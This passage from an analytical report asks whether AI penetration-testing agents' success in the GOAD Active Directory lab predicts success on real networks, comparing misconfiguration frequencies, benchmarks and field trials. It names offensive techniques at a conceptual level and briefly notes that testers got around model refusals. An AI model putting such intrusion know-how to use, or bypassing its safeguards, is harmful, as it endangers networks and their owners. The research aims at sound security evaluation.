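| Password identical to the username, or written in the account's description | At least one crackable password of any kind: 46% of environments | Picus; its own customers | Unmeasured |
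| Password shared between computers | Eighth in a ranking of test findings | Vonahi; gives no share | Unmeasured |
| Logins that an intruder can intercept | Near the top of the same ranking | Vonahi; gives no share | Unmeasured |
| Certificate server open to relay attacks | None | – | Unmeasured |
| Risky constrained delegation | None | – | Unmeasured |
| Linked database servers | None | – | Unmeasured |
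| User list and shared folder open without an account | None | – | Unmeasured |
| Weak trust between forests | None | – | Unmeasured |

Only one of the ten GOAD weaknesses with a measured frequency looks rare, so the lab is not made up of unusual faults. Another nine weaknesses have no usable frequency, including rights over other people's accounts, which are the main weakness in the lab's parent domain.

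Some of the scan rules detect something slightly different from what GOAD contains. For example, InfoGuard's 38% for Kerberoasting covers only members of administrator groups. The user that GOAD's documentation marks as open to Kerberoasting administers a database server but is not listed as a domain admin. An intruder who guessed this user's password would still need further steps to take over the domain.

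GOAD's policy passwords also differ from those behind InfoGuard's figure, which counts domains where PingCastle recovered a password from Group Policy settings. GOAD has two passwords, one in a script and one encrypted, in the folder from which AD distributes its policies. Every user can read that folder, so the danger is similar, but PingCastle might not report either password.

GOAD also has both halves of the print spooler attack, a reachable spooler and unconstrained delegation, whereas InfoGuard's 56% counts only the spooler.

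The list of techniques also includes a route from the child domain to its parent, which the table omits because it is not a misconfiguration. Every company with several domains in one forest has this route, because an intruder who fully controls one domain can generally take over the rest.

### Five weaknesses at once

InfoGuard's figures allow a rough estimate of how unusual GOAD's combination of weaknesses is. The five relevant findings are Kerberoastable administrators (38%), accounts without pre-authentication (7.6%), certificate templates that let the requester choose the name (9.6%), Group Policy passwords (18.8%) and a reachable print spooler (56%). GOAD has clear equivalents of the pre-authentication, certificate and spooler findings, but only variants of the other two.

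If the five weaknesses were unrelated, the share of domains with at least one would be:

1 − (0.62 × 0.924 × 0.904 × 0.812 × 0.44) = 81%

and the share with all five would be:

0.38 × 0.076 × 0.096 × 0.188 × 0.56 = 0.03%

| | All five kinds | The three clear equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| At least one, if unrelated | 81% | 63% |
| All of them, if unrelated | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| At least one, under any relationship | 56–100% | 56–73% |
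| All of them, under any relationship | 0–7.6% | 0–7.6% |

The figures in the last two rows hold however the weaknesses are related. At least 56% of domains have at least one of the five, because 56% have the spooler finding. At most 7.6% have all five, because only 7.6% have an account without pre-authentication. Most real domains therefore share at least one of these weaknesses with GOAD, but very few share all five.

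These figures are for single domains, but GOAD has three. None has all five weaknesses, because the certificate server is in one domain and the account marked for Kerberoasting is in another. An organisation with three domains is a fairer comparison. If its domains were independent, the chance of finding a weakness in at least one would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the frequency in a single domain. For missing pre-authentication, the chance rises from 7.6% to 21%.

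The chance of finding all five weaknesses rises from 0.03% in a single domain to 1.8%, or about one in 56, across a whole organisation. For the three clear equivalents, it rises from 0.4% to 5%. Judged on those five weaknesses, comparing GOAD with a single domain therefore makes it look about 60 times as unusual as it is. But GOAD has many more than five weaknesses, and each extra one makes a full match less likely.

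### Neglected domains and working routes

Real weaknesses are probably not independent. An administrator who has left old passwords in policy files for ten years may also have ignored the service accounts. The next table shows how much this could matter, assuming that a fifth of all domains are neglected. The rates for neglected domains are invented, chosen so that the overall frequencies still match InfoGuard's.

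| Weakness | All domains (measured) | Neglected fifth (invented) | Other domains (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberoastable administrator | 38% | 90% | 25% |
| Account without pre-authentication | 7.6% | 30% | 2% |
| Template that lets the requester choose the name | 9.6% | 36% | 3% |
| Group Policy password | 18.8% | 60% | 8.5% |
| Reachable print spooler | 56% | 90% | 47.5% |

If the weaknesses are unrelated within each group, 73% of domains have at least one, compared with 81% without clustering. About 1% have all five, roughly 36 times the share without clustering, and nearly all of these are neglected domains. Clustering therefore produces more domains with none of the five and more that resemble GOAD.

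A weakness can also be present without being usable. An account in a real domain may be open to Kerberoasting but have a random password that an attacker can't guess. GOAD's builders have to give such an account a guessable password so that trainees can practise the attack.

Suppose intruders could guess the passwords of a third of the accounts open to Kerberoasting or AS-REP roasting, half of the Group Policy passwords still worked, a quarter of the domains with a reachable spooler also had a usable delegation fault, and every faulty template could be exploited. If the weaknesses were unrelated, the share of domains with at least one working route would fall from 81% to about 40%.

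An agent that completed each working route half the time would then succeed in 97% of networks where all five worked, but in only 22% of real domains. The conversion rates are invented, and real domains also have routes outside these five, so 22% is not a forecast. But the calculation shows that an agent could score almost perfectly in a lab with many weaknesses and still fail in most real domains, even if every weakness in the lab were realistic.

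*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 19 papers on AI hacking agents. Happe and Cito recall that their own early tests used a training machine with several parallel weaknesses, and the models kept exploiting the same easy ones. They later gave each class of weakness its own machine. The original machine ran Linux, but the same could happen in GOAD, where they count dozens of potential attack paths.

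### Size, dead ends and defences

GOAD has five servers and, by Happe and Cito's count, 30 users. That is large for this field, since each task targeted a single machine in all but two of the papers they reviewed. Newer test networks are not much bigger. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes a simulated technology company with about 20 machines and 22 user accounts.

Weaknesses are also far more concentrated in the lab. GOAD's documentation lists 27 users, 21 of whom have a weakness or a right useful to an attacker. A domain with 2,200 users, the average in the PingCastle benchmark, would need about 1,700 such users to match that rate.

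The share of users with an attack path is less extreme. In GOAD's parent domain, at least eight of the nine users who are not domain admins have a documented chain of permissions that leads to control of the domain. That share, at least 89%, is not far above SpecterOps's average of 70% for its customers, but it is much higher than the roughly 0.02% reported for one university.

The chains vary greatly in length. One of the eight users has full control of the Domain Admins group and needs only one step. Another needs eight steps, passing through four other users and three groups. Following the longer chain shows much more planning ability, but a test that records only domain takeover would give an agent the same score for either chain.

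The version of the lab matters too. In a copy of version 2 published by the GitHub user hilarex, seven of the same nine users were one step from a domain admin account, the Domain Admins group or the domain controller. The current documentation lists only two such users. Dos Santos tested agents on version 2, whereas Happe and Cito used version 3. If dos Santos's lab had the same permissions as that copy, an easier lab may explain a little of the gap between their results. The expert instructions and working account that dos Santos gave the agents probably explain more.

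Large real networks also have far more dead ends. XM Cyber's median organisation had about 15,000 weak points, not all of them involving AD. About 300 were useful, which is more than the total number of weaknesses in GOAD, and the other 14,700 or so were less useful. An agent that picked weak points at random would find a useful one about once in 50 attempts. GOAD's builders chose most of its weaknesses because they help an attacker get further into the network.

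Dead ends are a particular problem for agents that misjudge their own findings. In dos Santos's tests, models working without the NeuroSploit program produced 3.2 times as many false positives as models working with it. An agent can check all its mistaken leads in a lab with a few dozen accounts, but in a network with thousands it could use up its whole budget on them.

GOAD has some defences. Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus, is on by default on four of its five servers. Its optional extras include a monitoring system that displays alerts and a hardened workstation that blocks a common way of stealing credentials from memory. Researchers who want a harder test could install these without building a new lab.

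Monitoring alone may not stop an agent. The simulated company in *Synthetic APTs* had monitoring software on all eight managed machines, but in an earlier evaluation a single AI attacker took over the network in one session because nobody was defending it. A simulated military network took several sessions, most of which ended in only partial compromise.

In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) tested detection systems more directly by inviting 52 people in 12 teams to attack a test network and deducting points for every alert. Of the 32 attack techniques the teams used, 11 triggered no alert in any of the systems. More than 90% of the alerts from the open-source systems were false alarms, so staff at a real company could easily overlook a genuine one.

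The result probably overstates how easily an intruder could hide. Competitors saw the alerts almost immediately and could change tactics, whereas a real intruder rarely knows what the defenders can see. Kern and colleagues also switched off tools that block attacks, and simulated very little ordinary user activity. Their network is better suited to testing whether an attack is visible than to testing whether it would succeed.

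### The case that test networks exaggerate

The best evidence for exaggeration comes from Horizon3.ai, which has run its NodeZero software in both GOAD and its customers' networks. *NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025) reports that NodeZero took over the whole lab in just over 14 minutes. The firm had made GOAD harder than usual by installing all the latest patches and running it in Amazon's cloud, where intruders cannot intercept logins in the usual way.

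In customers' networks, NodeZero took an average of 14 hours to achieve its first "critical impact", which might be no more than finding a sensitive file. That is 60 times as long as its GOAD run, usually for a much smaller success. NodeZero also compromised only an estimated 11 or 12 domains per 100 internal tests. If customers' networks were as weak as GOAD, both figures should have been much closer to the GOAD result.

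The gap may have other causes. Software takes longer to scan thousands of machines than five, even if the network is just as weak. Repeat tests after repairs also lower the rate of compromises. The 14 minutes come from a single demonstration that a vendor chose to publish. So the factor of 60 does not measure how much weaker GOAD is, but for GOAD to be typical, size and repeat testing would have to explain a very large difference.

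Horizon3.ai draws the opposite conclusion. Its *How to Run NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes the lab's faults as "the type we see all the time in client environments", and the measured frequencies broadly support this claim about the kinds of fault. In a press release on Presseportal, a company executive goes further and argues that the 14 minutes show "how quickly attackers using similar methods could do the same" in real environments. The company's own averages contradict this as a general claim, although its fastest customer test reached a critical impact in 60 seconds.

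GOAD was never intended to be typical. Orange Cyberdefense compares it to a well-known practice website that contains as many common web weaknesses as possible. The project now also includes several harder labs. Mayfly277's *Dracarys* describes one that has only three machines, two of them running Windows Server 2025, and is "not for beginners". Another, Ninja Hacker Academy, requires players to take over two domains without being given an account.

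Success in one of these labs would be clearer evidence that an agent can manage with few routes, although every challenge still has a solution.

### The case that they understate

The opposite argument starts from what real networks have and the labs leave out. GOAD's domain controllers run Windows Server 2016 or 2019. Among InfoGuard's 250 domains, 21 had a domain controller running Windows Server 2008, 10 had one running Windows Server 2012 and 3 had one running Windows Server 2003. Some domains may have had more than one of these, so between 8% and 14% had a domain controller with an obsolete operating system. In another nine domains, Group Policy added all users to a local group on some computers, which can make everyone an administrator there.

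GOAD lacks some common attack routes because it doesn't include the products they depend on. The standard lab has no Microsoft mail server, although leftover rights from such servers are among the faults that Microsoft's incident responders keep finding. The project offers one as an optional extra, which needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The main lab's documentation also doesn't list a backup server, a password vault or a connection to Microsoft's cloud identity system.

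Researchers also continue to find new faults in products that companies have used for years. SpecterOps' *WriteAccountRestrictions (WAR)* (2025) covers failover clusters, which are groups of Windows servers that take over from one another when one fails. It reports data on misconfigurations that would let an intruder gain control of a cluster. In the most common one by far, a built-in group such as "Everyone" or all domain computers had a permission over the cluster's accounts that could be used to impersonate other users.

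If the group is all domain computers and any user can add a computer, as in 68% of InfoGuard's domains, any employee could in effect obtain that permission. The article ranks paths within the author's data and does not give the share of companies affected. But an agent that had learned only GOAD's weaknesses would not look for this one.

A larger network can also be easier to break into. If each service account has a 2% chance of having a guessable password, a network with five such accounts has a 10% chance of containing at least one guessable password, and a network with 200 has a 98% chance. The same applies to careless permissions and to administrators who log in to the wrong machine. This may be one reason Positive Technologies' testers could take full control of every company they tested from the inside.

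These are good reasons to think that many real networks have a route to domain admin, and that GOAD lacks some of those routes. They are weaker evidence that real networks are easier to attack. The intruder has to find the one guessable password among 200 accounts, and human testers often needed several days. An obsolete domain controller or a faulty cluster also helps only an intruder who recognises it.

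An intruder can find a working route more easily in GOAD than in a real network, because GOAD has so many of them in so small a space. Real networks also have a wider variety of systems in which a route might lie, and probably require more effort to keep track of what the intruder has found. For an agent, the number of routes is likely to matter more, since it needs only one to succeed and GOAD has dozens.

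### How other builders choose weaknesses

Most builders of test networks choose weaknesses from lists of known attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), for example, describes a test company of 33 virtual machines. The machines' weaknesses come from a CISA list published in 2021, a standard list of web application flaws, and the public MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques. Three machines have flaws that had become public only weeks before.

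Such lists are good evidence that attackers use a technique, but they do not show how many companies are open to it. A network with one machine for each item will have many more weaknesses per machine than a company where most machines are sound. Happe and Cito also recommend "Top 10" lists as broad guidance, but warn that attackers move on to other methods once defenders have dealt with those listed.

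Researchers who work with artificial directory graphs make similar choices. The simulated attackers in *Optimizing Cyber Defense in Dynamic Active Directories through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) start at points picked at random from the 40 furthest from domain admin, so they face longer paths than a typical user would. Ngo made two larger networks by multiplying a generator's default settings by five and by ten, which makes the calculation harder without making the networks' errors more typical.

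Kern and colleagues came closest to using measured frequencies. They combined aggregate audit results supplied by PingCastle with published research and collections of penetration-testing techniques, then rated each candidate for frequency and impact. Their final selection included Kerberoasting, AS-REP roasting and guessing common passwords across many accounts.

Because weaknesses were chosen for impact as well as frequency, an uncommon one could still be included. For example, InfoGuard found accounts open to AS-REP roasting in only 7.6% of domains, but every team in the competition faced a network designed to include that weakness. The frequencies helped decide which kinds of weakness to include, but not how many networks should have each one.

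Kern and colleagues also checked realism by comparing the competitors' behaviour with an official advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. They report that the competition covered all 28 applicable techniques, of which 19 appeared in the competitors' own accounts and 9 in the recorded traces. This is evidence that people attacked the network realistically, but it doesn't show whether the network had a realistic number of faults.

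A better test for AI agents would use many networks instead of one. Researchers could build 100 small domains and distribute the weaknesses at InfoGuard's rates, so that 38 had a Kerberoastable administrator, 19 had a Group Policy password, 10 had the faulty certificate template and so on. If they assigned the five weaknesses independently, about 19 of the domains would have none of them. Some of the vulnerable accounts would also need strong passwords. An agent's success rate across the 100 domains would then depend on both how often an attack route exists and how well the agent follows one.

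The technical work looks manageable, because GOAD's scripts already build each lab from a single configuration file that lists its accounts and settings. Getting the data is harder. Researchers would need to know which weaknesses occur together, how many of the vulnerable accounts have guessable passwords, and how common the nine unmeasured weaknesses are. Scanning firms could use reports they already hold to publish which weaknesses occur together, without naming customers.

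## AI agents in production networks

The most direct way to check whether results from test networks apply to real ones is to run an agent on a network that people use for work. Very few organisations have allowed this and published what happened. The best-documented trial was at a university that did not use Active Directory for logins, and the trials on real AD networks come from firms that sell security products or services.

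Some laboratory studies can be mistaken for field trials. Happe and Cito tested their agent on GOAD, a laboratory network, though they write in a later report that it tests "live enterprise networks". Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues (2026) had an agent start outside a network and gain domain admin rights, but the network was in a laboratory they controlled.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten professional testers and AI agents performed on a large university's computer science networks. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which were reachable only through a VPN. Most machines ran Unix-based systems, and only a few ran Windows. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and enforced strict patching. The researchers did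 not add or remove any machines, so the weaknesses were ones the university already had.

Each tester received $2,000 and a student-level account, and worked for about ten hours over up to four days. The rules allowed almost any attack on the listed machines but prohibited deleting data or disrupting services.

The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to sub-agents and a separate component that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran one version with GPT-5 and another with a mix of models, and scored the first ten hours of each run. OpenAI supported the work with an unrestricted gift, and some of the researchers are affiliated with Gray Swan AI, an AI security company.

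Each valid finding earned points for difficulty and severity:

points = difficulty of detection + difficulty of exploitation + severity weight

The two difficulty ratings ran from 1 to 10, and the severity weight ran from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. A participant who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it had a fifth of the exploitation rating subtracted from their score, instead of the full rating added. The table's last column shows results on Cybench, a set of laboratory hacking puzzles.

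| Participant | Reports | Valid | Score | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | – |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | – |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 45.9% |

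The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but the agents were less reliable. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid, compared with 15 of the 22 from the two ARTEMIS runs. Six of the other seven ARTEMIS reports were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page.

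The agent may also have placed second partly because the researchers knew this network. They write that they designed a second version of its software after comparing ARTEMIS with one of the strongest professionals. If the mixed-model run used that version, its design drew on a human's attack on the same network.

ARTEMIS often missed weaknesses it could have exploited. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control device with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the device and moved on. When later given hints, the GPT-5 version found this and three other weaknesses it had missed, each at least once. An agent with this problem would do better in GOAD because there is much less to overlook there.

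### How much of the trial concerned Active Directory

Very little of the trial concerned AD. The university managed logins with a Linux-based Kerberos system, and the published findings include no Kerberoasting, unsafe delegation, faulty certificate templates or excessive directory permissions. All ten professionals gained system or administrator access somewhere, often through default passwords on hardware for managing servers remotely, but the findings don't show any human or agent taking over a domain.

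The closest parallel to GOAD was a directory that anyone on the network could read without an account. One professional reported that it exposed 27,000 users, while GOAD's open user list has about 30. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS also found anonymous directory access, along with a credential. Another professional found file sharing without signing and unsafe ways of looking up computer names, both of which GOAD also has.

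The scores reward difficulty as well as severity, so they don't measure how close anyone came to controlling the whole network. Reading the directory and finding a credential earned 10 points because it was critical in severity but easy to exploit. Carrying out a high-severity attack through the printing service was worth 15 points because it was hard, although an intruder would usually prefer the easy route.

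The study gives better evidence on whether laboratory scores predict field performance. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent solved almost the same share of the laboratory puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much on the live network. CyAgent solved fewer puzzles with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5 but scored slightly higher on the live network. Incalmo, which was built for attacks across several machines, found nothing because its rigid plan stalled during early exploration.

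These comparisons rest on single runs, so the small differences could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS improves a model's planning without adding security knowledge, which would explain why it helped little on the puzzles. GOAD's tasks are longer than the puzzles and require longer plans, so GOAD may be a better guide to performance on the university network. However, nobody ran ARTEMIS on both networks.

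### Two trials on real AD networks

Sophos tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, on one of its own older office networks. McKerchar's *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here’s what it found* (April 2026) reports 23 useful findings and says that exploring the directory took three hours instead of three days. That comparison leaves out writing the agent's rules and procedures, which took most of the team's time.

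Sophos' *pentesting-skills*, the published material from the trial, includes instructions for exploring AD with an account, covering Kerberoasting, delegation and attack paths. The agent still had to adapt when one route was blocked. It suggested renting a cloud computer to crack a stolen password hash, and did so once the team agreed.

The title of a later Sophos video, *We Gave OpenClaw Red Team Tools (It Found Domain Admin)* (2026), implies that the agent found a route to full control of the domain, but doesn't make clear whether it used that route. Sophos also chose a network that its own testers had not attacked for a while, to give the agent a decent chance of finding something. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed in a typical company.

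KomodoSec's *From Low-Privileged User to Multiple Domain Admin Paths* gives a clearer account of a takeover. The firm's agent, AigentX, started with an ordinary employee's account at an unnamed large company. That account had permission to read the local administrator passwords that LAPS had set for several machines. On one of those machines, the agent found the password of a service account that administered another server. A domain admin account was logged in there, and the server's security software was off. The agent stole the admin's credentials and took control of the domain.

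AigentX also found a setting in certificate services that let an ordinary user obtain a certificate in the built-in administrator's name, and a domain admin service account open to Kerberoasting. InfoGuard found Kerberoastable administrators in 38% of domains. InfoGuard's two counts don't cover the certificate fault, but Microsoft's 30–40% estimate includes faults of that kind. None of the published scans shows how often ordinary users can read LAPS passwords.

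So at least one large company had several of the same kinds of weakness as GOAD at once, without anybody planting them. KomodoSec sells the agent and chose which test to publish, so this case doesn't show how often such combinations occur. The firm says the work took a few hours and estimates that people would have needed roughly two weeks.

### The same product in GOAD and in customers' networks

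Horizon3.ai's NodeZero is the only product here with published results from both the GOAD test network and production networks. It took over GOAD in 14 minutes but took over a far smaller share of its customers' domains. The way it took over GOAD helps explain the difference.

According to Sunkavally, NodeZero began with a user list that anyone could read and found a password written in one account's description. In the separate forest, it then guessed the password of an account without pre-authentication and used a certificate fault to become a domain admin. InfoGuard found accounts without pre-authentication in 7.6% of domains. If this certificate fault is about as common as each of the two certificate faults InfoGuard counted, and is unrelated to missing pre-authentication, fewer than 1% of domains would have both weaknesses. NodeZero would look for other routes in the remaining domains,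 but few of them would have as many as GOAD.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable. The customer tests took place in 2024 and the GOAD run in August 2025, and the software may have improved in between. The customer results also include many repeat tests.

*NodeZero Solves GOAD* describes NodeZero as a combination of language-model reasoning, established tools and a graph that guides the attack. It warns that language models alone "tend to wander, repeat, or forget".

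### How field conditions changed the task

| Trial | Weaknesses and scale | Human help and limits | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Real; about 8,000 machines, few running Windows | A researcher watched every run and could stop it | IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally block |
| McKerchar | Real; an older network that the firm expected to have faults | The team wrote the procedures and approved some steps | Monitoring raised many alerts, which the team had expected |
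| KomodoSec | Real; one large company | People approved the attack plan and checked the findings | Security software was off on one server along the route |
| *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* | Real; more than 50,000 tests | Customers started the tests, which then ran automatically | Live networks, often tested again after repairs |

Some of these conditions made the agents' task easier than a real intrusion. At the university, the IT staff lifted blocks for the test that an intruder doing the same things would have run into. At Sophos, the agent was deliberately noisy, and McKerchar expects that a stealthy test would have needed a different design. Neither trial shows whether an agent could reach its goal before defenders stopped it.

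Other conditions limited the agents. Researchers have to forbid actions that might crash a server or lock people out, but an intruder might take them anyway. Sophos had to find ways around regular refusals from the models it used. The university trial used models from 2025, which are considerably weaker than current ones.

Network size may matter less to an AI agent than to a human tester. TrustedSec's November 2026 article *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that AI attack programs get results through persistence and the number of things they try. An agent with a large budget could check thousands of dead ends that a person would have to skip, but each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the agent.

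### Intrusions by real attackers

Real attackers now use agents too. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which agents helped an intruder breach a company in less than ten hours. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard tools. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) gives advice on defending against intruders who use ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing program.

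These cases are evidence that agents can successfully attack real organisations. Comparing the victims' networks with GOAD would require knowing which directory weakness, if any, let the agent gain more control. This can't be inferred from the speed of a breach. An agent could compromise a company's network in ten hours by Kerberoasting or by finding an administrator's password in a text file, and in the second case AD might be soundly configured.

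In a June 2026 intrusion investigated by the security firm Huntress, the attacker used AI to write a script rather than having an AI agent run the attack. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the attacker logged in with stolen credentials and ran the script to list the directory's users, computers, groups and trusts. Any account can read most of this by default, so the script didn't need a misconfiguration.

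### What a paired trial would need to measure

None of the trials above was a proper paired trial, which would run the same version of an agent in a test network and in a sample of real ones, with the same instructions, starting account and time limit.

Adding a laboratory copy of each company's directory would be even more useful. SpecterOps's LudusHound can already build a test network from a map of a live one, and Lin and colleagues plan to make replicas for repeated testing. Suppose an agent took control in 90% of runs on GOAD, 50% of runs on the copies and 30% of runs on the live networks. The drop from 90% to 50% would come from differences in weaknesses and network size between GOAD and the copies, and the drop from 50% to 30% would come from whatever the copies lacked, such as defenders and working users. The copies would also need realistic passwords, which a map of permissions does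 not contain.

The researchers would also have to find out whether each live network had a usable attack route. Deng and colleagues point out that some real systems may have none. Experienced human testers could search the same networks for a week or two. If they found a route that the agent missed, the agent would have failed. If neither found one, the network might have no usable route, or both might have missed it.

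For each run, the researchers would need to record whether the agent took control of the domain, which weaknesses it used, how long it took, how many of its reports were false and how often a person helped. Defenders could respond normally in a randomly chosen half of the networks and only watch in the rest. Comparing the two groups would show how much the defenders' responses affect the results.

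Measuring how often agents can take over company networks would require a much larger sample than the trials so far have used. If an agent took over 3 of 10 randomly chosen companies, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%. A margin of error of ten percentage points would need a sample of about 100 companies.

The NSA already runs a programme large enough for such a comparison, offering small American defence contractors free tests with NodeZero. SC Media's *Free NSA cyber services program expands* reports that the programme covered 200 organisations in its first year and planned to cover 1,000 in 2025. The first year's tests took 20,000 hours and found 50,000 vulnerabilities, 70% of which the contractors had addressed. These figures don't show how many contractors had a route to domain admin. If the NSA published the share of contractors whose domain NodeZero took over in their first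 test, and Horizon3.ai ran the same version on GOAD, the two results would be much closer to a direct comparison than anything published so far.
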